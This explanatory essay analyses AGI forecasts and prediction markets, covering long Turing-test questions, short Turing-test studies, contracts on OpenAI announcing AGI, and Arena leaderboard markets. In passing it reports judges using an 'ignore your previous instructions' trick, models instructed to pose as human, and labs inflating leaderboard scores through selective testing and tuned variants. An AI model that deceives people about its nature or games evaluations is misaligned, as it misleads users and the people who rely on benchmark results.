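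The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts, used a question similar to question 5121. It kept the two-hour adversarial test and the two benchmarks but replaced the robot's car task with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar and the institute report a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the median for question 5121 was 2040. The Metaculus crowd expected success soonest, even though its version included the robot. The three groups' medians were up to 20 years apart on very similar criteria, so who was forecasting apparently mattered more than the differences between the questions.

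The median for question 5121 has since moved in both directions. It was 4 April 2030 in Metaculus' figures from February 2025, and July 2032 by August 2025. In a Metaculus listing stored between July and October 2026, it was 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

In October 2025, the median forecast for the long, informed Turing test on its own was 10 May 2029, about three years before the median for question 5121 that August. This suggests that forecasters did not expect the test to be the last of that question's criteria to be met. The comparison is rough, since 175 people had answered the question about the test and 1,741 had answered question 5121.

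### What short tests have found

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the result that people most often cite as a pass. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judge and as human witness. The judge chatted with one person and one program on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, got 56%. Without the persona, the two models got 36% and 38%, while ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%.

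A score of 73% is in one way worse than 50%, because judges who could not tell the difference would pick the program half the time. These judges noticed a difference but misread it, and a judge who knew about the persona could have reversed the verdict and been right 73% of the time. On that evidence, GPT-4.5 was more convincing than a person but still distinguishable from one.

A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a forum discussion of the paper, pointed out that the study meets a standard Turing himself mentioned. His 1950 prediction concerned an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. But the study falls far short of the criteria in these forecasting questions. The median conversation contained eight messages, so a typical judge asked about four questions. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

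Two later experiments used the same kind of judge and extended the finding. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 online workers and 15-minute conversations. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 passed for human 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 again 56%. The unchanged Llama figure is slightly misleading, because the first test included undergraduates, who were harder to fool. Among online workers alone, Llama had scored 65% in five minutes, so the extra time may have helped the judges, though the difference could also be chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finland, in which judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

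It is still unclear whether experts would do better. Judges who said they knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate in Jones and Bergen's first two experiments. However, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or used known tricks, such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions, and an expert would presumably begin with those. Another commenter in the forum discussion tried the test online and identified the human within two questions by asking how many words the first question contained. The program answered eight and stuck to it, but the correct answer was nine.

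The length of the test may matter even more than the judge's expertise. In the 15-minute version, each conversation had a median of 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge. At that pace, a two-hour interview would allow about 88 questions. Suppose each question has an independent 2% chance of exposing the program. The chance that it goes undetected for n questions is 0.98ⁿ, which is 92% for four questions (about five minutes), 80% for 11 and 17% for 88. A flaw that five-minute tests would rarely expose could therefore decide a two-hour one. Real questions aren't independent, and a good judge would return to any subject that had produced an odd answer, which would make the long test even harder for the program.

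### Whether a pass would come too late

The main objection also stems from this severity. An expert judge will spend the two hours on whatever AI is worst at, so a system has to reach human level in its weakest skill before it can pass. By then its other skills may be far beyond human level. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a forecasting group, notes that people might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. If so, a forecast of the pass date would be a poor guide to when governments or workers need to be ready.

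The objection is sound for anyone who cares about a particular ability, since a company could automate its software development with a system that miscounts words. But it is weaker against a question about generality. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors define a perfectly general system as one that succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty, and a long search for weak spots is a reasonable way to look for exceptions. A question about when AI will have no important gaps will naturally resolve late.

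The judge looks for anything unlike a person, and much of that is not a weakness in capability. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts cited a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity. The researchers also delayed the programs' replies in proportion to message length, because an instant paragraph would have revealed the programs as machines. Even a system with no gaps in its abilities could fail by knowing too much or replying too fast. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is "increasingly" measuring humanlikeness.

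Some traders think the test will soon measure nothing useful. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one argues that judges who know the latest flaws of AI will fill the test with trick questions that will be out of date in two years and that many human participants will also fail. The wager's ranking rule partly addresses this by comparing the computer with human foils who face the same judges. But the rule doesn't help if the judges become so suspicious that they mark nearly everybody as a machine, because the computer must also convince two of them that it is human.

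A lagging test can still be informative, but mainly when a system passes. Suppose the chance that general capability exists by some date is 40%, that a generally capable system would pass by then 35% of the time, and that a lesser system would pass 5% of the time. A pass raises the chance of general capability to 82%, while the absence of a pass lowers it only to 31%. A string of failures, or the fact that nobody has held a test, is therefore weak evidence that general capability doesn't exist.

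### Passing without learning

The opposite worry is that a system could pass and still lack something essential. The Manifold user tailcalled opened a market on this, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, and gave the example of a rigid model that can't create truly new capabilities for itself. The market resolves YES if question 5121 resolves and tailcalled finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI. As a rough guide, tailcalled will consider whether the system could run a company or develop new medicines if it had more scale and resources, or whether some fundamental limitation prevents it. In April 2026 the market stood at 76%, but only seven people had traded on it, so the figure is evidence of little more than a few people sharing the concern.

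Traders with positions in the "AGI before 2026" market had the same dispute. After the market's creator deleted his account, one trader proposed adopting the rules of *AGI When?*. Others objected that the original definition included the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", which the Turing test would not require. The proposer thought anything less than a true AGI was unlikely to pass a long, informed test, and he considered a pass at least a necessary condition.

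The two sides may have different kinds of learning in mind. In two hours a judge can invent a card game or a small language, explain it and see how well each candidate picks it up. Neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for that task, so the conversation can test learning in Chollet's sense more directly than a fixed benchmark can. However, none of the three sets of rules requires a judge to try this, and ordinary judges prefer small talk. A two-hour interview also can't show whether a system gets better at a job over months. A model might learn the card game during the conversation and retain nothing afterward, and the judge wouldn't find out because the rules don't provide for a second meeting. Bringing the same candidates back a week later would be an easy improvement.

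### A test that depends on lying

A capable model may also fail a Turing test because it refuses to pretend to be human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". One trader on the "AGI before 2026" market argues that the first AGIs will come from large companies that try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a market based on a test of deception will resolve a year or two late.

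So far, models' refusal to pose as human has not been much of an obstacle. GPT-4.5, a commercial model, played a slang-using youth because the researchers told it to. The persona doubled its score without adding to its abilities, so a result can depend heavily on the instructions. But lying consistently for two hours to an expert who keeps asking whether the model is human is more demanding than five minutes of invented small talk. If leading models refused, someone could train an openly available model to do it, provided that the model was good enough and someone was willing to pay.

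Under the wager's rules, Kurzweil, the committee's members and the foundation can each call a session, though Kurzweil or a committee member who calls one before 2029 has to fund it. The rules provide for a final session in 2029. This makes a ruling much more likely than under question 5121, where the organizer, the computer and the money have to come from elsewhere. The rules will also help separate serious attempts from publicity. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when promoters announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil did not concede that the test was over and expected a long period of dubious claims.

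Forecasters disagree widely even about this well-specified contest. In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave a pass an 85% chance. Three months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. The Manifold market pays only when the foundation announces a winner, so its traders must also consider how the committee will behave and whether one of the bettors might concede.

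The forecast on *AGI When?* moved even more sharply. The expected year displayed on Manifold rose from 2031 in April 2025 to 2046 by May 2026. This figure is an average, not a median, and traders understand 2049 to include all later years. An average of 2046 means that the years up to 2030 have a combined probability of at most 16%. When the average was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%.

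AI systems improved greatly in between, so the price probably didn't move because traders lost faith in the technology. A few large bets may have moved it. Traders may also have come to doubt that anyone would hold a suitable test, a doubt some had already raised in the comments. The market's question is when a system "capable of passing" will exist, but the draft criteria don't include a way for Manifold to establish that without a test.

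## Contracts that pay when a company announces AGI

Announcement contracts pay if a named company, usually OpenAI, claims to have built AGI. The resolver only has to read what the company said, whereas a forecast that depends on a long Turing test has to wait until somebody organizes one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sets a standard of performance and leaves out how a system learned. The contracts don't require OpenAI to use this definition or any other when it claims to have built AGI.

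### The rules and the prices

Kalshi's contract dates from January 2024, when it appeared in *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), the register kept by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of such exchanges. Its registered name is "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", but traders see a stronger headline, reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The market resolves YES if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". The headline is too strong by Metaculus' standard, because a reader would take the price as the chance that OpenAI builds AGI rather than the chance that it announces AGI.

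Solflare lists Kalshi's prices, without a date, as 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If OpenAI makes no announcement before 2027, the chance of one in 2027 is then

(0.26 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.13

The same calculation gives 24% for 2028 and 2029 together, or about 13% a year. Traders were in effect pricing a steady yearly chance, much like the one that kept pushing back Metaculus' date for "weakly general" AI. That would be less strange if they thought the announcement depended on OpenAI's publicity than if they thought it depended on AI reaching some threshold of ability.

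Polymarket's rule requires OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" to announce by 31 December 2026 that OpenAI has created an AGI, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). The primary source is official information from the company, but the resolver will also use "a consensus of credible reporting". On 3 June 2026 the price was 12%, and people had traded only about $78,000 since the contract opened. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* shows that a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month had drawn $1.82 million. The previous year's AGI contract drew $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and ended with YES trading at a tenth of a cent.

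Metaculus asked a narrower question, *Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?* It drew 121 forecasters and resolved No. An earlier copy of the page showed a median of 1% and a mean of 5.5%, so a few people must have thought a claim much more likely than the rest did. The short window around a launch made the question easy to forecast, but forecasters could learn almost nothing about GPT-5 from a No that most of them already considered almost certain.

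### Whether "Welcome to the AGI era" counts

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was a serious test of these rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* reports that he expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

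The president of a company, speaking at its own press briefing, is surely an official representative, but it is much less clear that he announced anything. He stated a personal belief, hedged it with "might", and passed up an invitation to make it formal. But Axios and ACS both attributed the words to OpenAI in their headlines, and the resolver may consult credible reporting under Polymarket's rule. ClearMarket gave the contract a C for clarity months before the briefing, partly because the rule lists two kinds of source without specifying which prevails if they conflict.

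The stricter reading seems to fit the word "announces" better, since Brockman had an easy opportunity to declare AGI and didn't take it. Traders apparently still regarded an announcement as a future event. Four days after the briefing, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) advertised in its headline the odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027.

Small differences in wording would have mattered a great deal. Two play-money markets on Manifold, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* and *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, explicitly allowed claims by executives to count, and the first named Brockman as an example.

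| Contract | Who has to make the claim | Where the resolver looks |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative | Official information and credible reporting |
| Manifold, any claim in 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive, such as Altman or Brockman | Not fixed |
| Manifold, GPT-5 | OpenAI, when it releases the model | Press releases, blog posts, statements from key executives |

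Under the first Manifold rule, the same briefing would probably have produced a YES if it had taken place a year earlier. Kalshi's short rule is the hardest to apply because it doesn't specify whose statements count as the company's. Kalshi's contract on the first hardware device from OpenAI and the designer Jony Ive is more specific, listing Ive, Sam Altman and The New York Times among its sources.

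In interviews, it can also be unclear whose definition of AGI the speaker is using. On 22 March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). In September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time crediting Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

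A contract on an announcement by "any company" would have to deal with both remarks. Huang runs a company and made a flat claim in public, but his "we" presumably meant the industry, and the September post praised a customer's product. The contract could require a company to make the claim about its own system, in writing and under its own name. That would exclude Huang's remarks and Brockman's, but a company could then avoid a YES indefinitely by keeping its claims informal.

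### How the platforms settle an argument

Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show on 8 February 2026. The rapper Cardi B appeared on stage with other celebrities, danced and mouthed the lyrics, but had no microphone, and both had to decide whether this counted as performing. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, reports that bettors wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market and more than $10 million on Polymarket's.

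Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts resolve. Their definition of performing, which the law firm Steptoe quotes in its account of the dispute, excluded dancing or appearing on stage "without singing/playing instruments". But nobody could tell whether Cardi B was singing, so Kalshi used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities the rules don't cover. It paid both sides at the last price before it had paused trading, 74 cents for each NO contract and 26 cents for each YES. Somebody who had bought NO at 60 cents made 14 cents per contract, and somebody who had bought it at 90 cents lost 16. A YES holder complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The CFTC responded by stressing that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

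Polymarket's contract resolved YES on the grounds that a live, in-person appearance counted as a performance, although some traders disputed the ruling. Disputes on Polymarket go to holders of UMA tokens, who stake their tokens when they vote. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. The truth is usually the most obvious answer to converge on. Token holders also want people to trust the system, because their tokens lose value if nobody uses it.

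This works less well when there is no obvious truth. In 2025 Polymarket traders bet on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit. He appeared at the Pope's funeral in a smart jacket that most news organizations would not call a suit, and the voters ruled that it was not one. He kept wearing similar clothes, and journalists gradually began to call them suits. The voters' precedent now conflicted with press usage, and they changed sides several times before settling on NO. Usage of "AGI" could drift in the same way. If reporters come to describe Astra as the first AGI, voters may decide that Brockman's briefing was an announcement after all.

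Traders have already tried to reopen an old event. In February 2025, UMA voters decided that an apparent minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine did not amount to a deal. In March, some YES holders argued that the February agreement had qualified. They chose a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few token holders were likely to vote, and the vote moved towards YES. Astral Codex Ten reports no other case in which the voting genuinely broke down. Even so, a NO holder in the AGI contract has to worry about old remarks as well as new ones.

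Kalshi's settlement at the last price has a less obvious effect on what a price means. Suppose a contract has a 10% chance of a clear YES and a 20% chance of ending in a settlement of this kind. If a vague remark from an executive pushed the price to 60 cents before Kalshi paused trading, the contract would be worth

0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.22

to a trader who foresaw all this. A reader who took the 22 cents for the chance of an announcement would be too high by more than a factor of two. The possibility isn't confined to sports and music, because Kalshi also reserves the right, in its standard contract terms, to review an outcome "at its sole discretion" before it pays.

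### Traders who know what the company will say

OpenAI decides whether to announce AGI, and its staff may know the decision in advance. Some evidence suggests that people trade on such knowledge. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group critical of these markets, reports that a new Polymarket account bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch a web browser by the end of the month, and won soon afterwards. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the bettor had inside information. The group also reports that at least two candidates for governor of California bet on their own chances. The Information has reported that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week.

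Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for the other traders but should make prices more accurate, which is good for everyone who only wants the information. That argument is reasonable when the insider can't affect the outcome. But in an announcement contract, an executive could buy YES and then make the announcement. Even an honest insider would be adding information about OpenAI's press strategy, which isn't what most readers of the price want to learn.

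The AGI contract on Polymarket is probably too small to tempt a senior executive. A $10,000 bet at 12 cents would return about $83,000 if it won, which is more than the contract's total trading volume through June 2026, and placing the bet would drive up the price. An ordinary employee might find a smaller bet worthwhile. Outsiders who expect to trade against such employees have good reason to stay away, which keeps the market small.

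Kalshi also has a commercial tie to OpenAI. In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). Kalshi therefore has to interpret the statements of a business partner that is also its only named source for the ruling. Nothing suggests that the deal has affected a ruling, but a trader who lost on a close decision would surely bring it up.

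### What a declaration once cost

For years, OpenAI had stronger reasons than any bet to be careful about announcing AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to its technology. According to OpenAI's published account of its corporate structure, Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained it. Declaring AGI would thus have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable product from the company that had paid for much of it.

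This gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to contest any declaration. It also made a casual claim by an executive risky, since lawyers might have quoted it later. In the comments on Manifold's market for 2025, one trader argued for NO because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the market to resolve YES.

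The two companies announced changes to the arrangement in a joint statement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

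The agreement therefore required a panel to confirm OpenAI's claim, while the forecasting contracts pay on the claim alone. Had OpenAI declared AGI in early 2026 and the panel disagreed, Microsoft would have kept its share of the revenue, but holders of YES would still have collected their dollar. Even with billions at stake and ample legal help, the two companies relied on a panel to settle a question that traders were betting on under a rule of one or two sentences.

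In April 2026 the companies dropped the arrangement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, so declaring AGI no longer changed what either company owed. Brockman alluded to this change at the Astra briefing. Siegler concludes that OpenAI now treats AGI as a marketing term and has nothing to lose by using it.

The change altered what the contracts measure, even though their wording stayed the same. Under the old agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have had serious consequences and Microsoft had strong reason to challenge it, so a YES resolution would have been some evidence of the system's capability. A declaration made after April 2026 has few consequences, so a less capable system might be enough to prompt one.

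Prices provide weak evidence that traders adjusted. The Information reported, apparently late in 2025, that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement in the following year. If traders had started 2026 at 13% and kept a constant view of each month's chance, the price would have fallen to about 8% by early June because less of the year remained, but Polymarket's price was 12%. The end of the Microsoft clause may explain the difference, but so may better models, and a few modest bets can move a market this small.

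### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys a contract has to pay now and wait for the ruling. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying $1 in four years, and that the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the position earns no interest, the contract is worth

0.50 / 1.04⁴ ≈ 0.43

today. A buyer who thinks the chance is 50% will therefore refuse to pay more than 43 cents, and somebody who reads the price as a probability will be seven points too low.

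The same reasoning applies to NO contracts, so one with an even chance of paying is also worth 43 cents. Because YES and NO together cost $1, traders who put the chance of YES at 50% will stay out of the market when YES costs between 43 and 57 cents. The range is lopsided for unlikely events. A trader who puts the chance at 10% won't buy YES above 9 cents, but won't buy NO unless YES costs more than 23 cents. Below that, NO costs more than 77 cents, which is too much for a 90% chance of a dollar in four years. Enthusiasts can therefore keep a long shot overpriced. In an announcement contract, the delay mainly lowers the value of NO, since YES pays as soon as the company makes its claim and NO pays only at the deadline.

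Near the deadline the effect almost disappears. In one of the last trades in Polymarket's contract for 2025, a trader paid about $1,748 for NO contracts to gain $1.75. That gain is roughly nine days' interest at 4%, so the trade made sense only because the payout was close.

Some platforms deal with the problem by paying traders to wait. Kalshi pays interest on open positions as well as on idle cash. Polymarket has offered holding rewards, initially 4% a year, on selected long-dated markets. Where a platform pays about the market interest rate, the range of prices at which nobody wants to trade nearly disappears. Manifold instead lends traders play money against their positions, which lets them bet elsewhere but exposes them to larger losses. Metaculus doesn't have the problem because its forecasters stake nothing.

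That rate may depend on AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' argument that if AI were about to produce explosive growth, real interest rates should already reflect it. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more to invest. If the rate were 10% instead of 4%, the 50% chance of a dollar in four years would be worth only 34 cents. A platform that paid 4% would then no longer compensate its traders for waiting.

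Interest payments can't correct for a change in what money is worth to the winner. Some traders expect AGI to make nearly everything cheap, or to end in a catastrophe in which no one can spend anything. Let q be a trader's probability of YES, and let m be the value to her of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar in a world without it. Leaving interest aside, she will buy YES up to a price of

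p = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

If a trader thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving, but that a dollar will be worth a fifth as much to her if it does, she stops buying YES at 17 cents. Above that price she would do better to buy NO. A worker who expects AGI to take his job has the opposite incentive, because he would need the money most if AGI arrived. He might pay more than 50 cents for YES as insurance.

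Both traders would be responding to AGI itself, but these contracts pay when a company announces it. A dollar bought as much the day after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era as it had the day before. A trader who expects OpenAI's next claim to have as little effect on the dollar's value has no reason to discount her winnings.

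## Monthly markets on the best model, settled by a leaderboard

Every month, Polymarket and Kalshi run markets on which AI model will be "best" at the month's end. Both use the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Because Arena runs the leaderboard, OpenAI can't put its own model at the top the way it can announce AGI whenever it likes. The site launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena.

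These markets attract far more money than contracts on AGI. Polymarket's market for June 2026 drew $22.3 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). At about that time, Polymarket Explorer showed that the contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026 had drawn $78,000 from 504 traders. The busiest month between August 2025 and October 2026 was December 2025, at $36.3 million, about a hundred times what that year's AGI contract drew in total. Trading has since slowed, to $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's monthly markets drew about $12 million over those 15 months, compared with $202 million for Polymarket's.

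### The rules

Polymarket's traders bet on a company, while Kalshi's bet on a named model. The table gives the rules for December 2026 as DeFi Rate describes them, with details from *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's official contract terms.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Traders pick | A company | A named model |
| Time of the check | Noon, US Eastern time | 10 a.m., US Eastern time |
| Ranked by | "Rank" column | "Rank (UB)" |
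| Ties | Arena score, unrounded if necessary, then alphabetical order of companies | Arena score, then number of votes, then earlier release |
| Leaderboard unavailable | Wait until it returns; "Other" wins if it never does | Kalshi may determine the payouts |

Both platforms use the ranking with "style control", a setting that corrects for the length and formatting of answers, turned off. Polymarket has also run a version with it on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* says style control is on by default, so a visitor who opens the leaderboard without changing the settings may see a different ranking from the one that determines the payout.

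Kalshi's question is harder to win because it names models rather than companies. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost, while Polymarket paid holders of Anthropic in the first two months and Google in the third. Anyone who bought all of Kalshi's contracts for one of those months would have lost everything, even though some model was certain to come first. The same can happen when contracts name companies. Kalshi's year-end market on LiveBench's coding average, which scores models on programming problems instead of by votes, lists nine companies. If another company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%.

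The hour can matter too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as joining the text leaderboard on 30 September, the day of that month's check. Argon was first by mid-October, but Polymarket resolved its September market to Anthropic. The changelog doesn't give a time, so Argon may have appeared after the noon check or started with a lower score.

### From votes to ratings

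A visitor to Arena types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names, and only votes cast before that point count, as Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains. A simple count of wins would favor models that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating r such that

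P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Arena's software computes the ratings that best fit all the votes. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. Two models can be compared even if they have never faced each other, as long as a chain of opponents connects them.

The published scores stretch this scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which makes one unit of r about 174 points. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539, and Argon was second with 1,528. The 11-point gap is 0.063 units of r, so

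P(Carbon beats Argon) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.063)) ≈ 0.516

Voters who compared the two would prefer Carbon about 52% of the time.

With gaps this small, luck in the votes can change the order. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists mid-October scores of 1,525 ± 9 for Argon, 1,507 ± 8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,504 ± 3 for Claude Opus 4.6. If these margins of error are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, Argon's 18-point lead has a standard error of about 6 points, so it was almost certainly real. Under the same assumptions, the 3-point gap between the two Claude models has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that voters actually preferred Opus 4.6.

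Traders, however, are betting on the score that Arena will publish on the last day, whether or not it reflects voters' true preferences. New models' scores are the hardest to predict because they are based on few votes. Argon had 4,892 votes in mid-October, and if that number had doubled by the end of the month, luck alone would typically have moved its score by about 3 points. Opus 4.6 had 79,415 votes, so a few thousand more would hardly have affected its score.

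Since July 2026, Arena has also published AutoEval scores, in which a program trained on past votes predicts how people would vote on a new model. Arena reports that these predictions pick the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differ by more than 10 points, but that live voting can't separate models within 5 points of each other. Polymarket doesn't use AutoEval scores to settle its markets, but they give traders an early estimate of how a new model will score.

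### Raising a rating without raising ability

A company can improve its ranking by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice using records of 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper found that Meta privately tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google tested 10 between January and March.

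Each version's score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many scores tends to overstate the model's ability. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points to the score.

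Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped.

Arena's estimate is plausible if the versions are equally good. With margins like those in the October table, the luckiest of 50 identical copies would score about 13 points too high on average. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, a company would need versions whose scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, so voters would have to like some distinctly more than others. That seems possible, given the 38-point difference between Cohere's two versions, though their margins were wide. Fresh votes would not remove this kind of gain. Arena regards it as a benefit because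 the testing helps companies find their best models, but the testing finds the version that voters like best, which may be no more capable than the others.

The overlapping margins of error are a good defense of Arena's statistics, but they don't help traders much, because a contract pays in full based on the order of the scores even when the difference between them is noise.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena's data helped. They trained versions of a model on different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, which has 500 questions in the style of Arena's. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard. This does limit what the experiment shows about the leaderboard itself, but the pattern is what one would expect if the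 gains were specific to the benchmark. Labs also had unequal access to this data, since Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes.

Llama 4 is the best-known example of a company tailoring a model to the leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, and users wondered why the model they had didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. When Arena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd.

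Style can affect a ranking even when nobody is trying to exploit it, because voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and lists. Style control estimates how much these features sway the votes and removes that effect from the ratings. When Arena's researchers introduced it in 2024, the small model GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This fits what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy found, according to The Decoder: Claude 3.5 was among the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on Arena. Because the main markets use the uncorrected ranking, a company can still improve its chances by making its model's answers longer and more heavily formatted. It may not have to retrain the model, because Arena lets developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

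Traders could also try to vote for the model they have bet on. By a rough calculation from the Bradley–Terry formula, 40 or 50 extra wins would add about 3 points to the score of a model with Argon's 4,892 votes. The hidden names make this harder, since the trader would have to recognize the model from its answers. Arena also discards votes where a model has revealed its identity, and since September 2025 it has discarded votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

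### Changes to the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, to three for example. Arena did neither. Under the policy LMArena (2025) adopted that September, companies can still test several versions anonymously and receive the results in private. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models with at least 1,000 votes. If a score includes votes from before the model's release, it is marked "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. DeFi Rate's account of Polymarket's December rules mentions no exclusion for preliminary scores, so a newly released model could apparently win on a preliminary score. Because test results are private, a company's staff may also know how its next model will score before other traders know the model exists.

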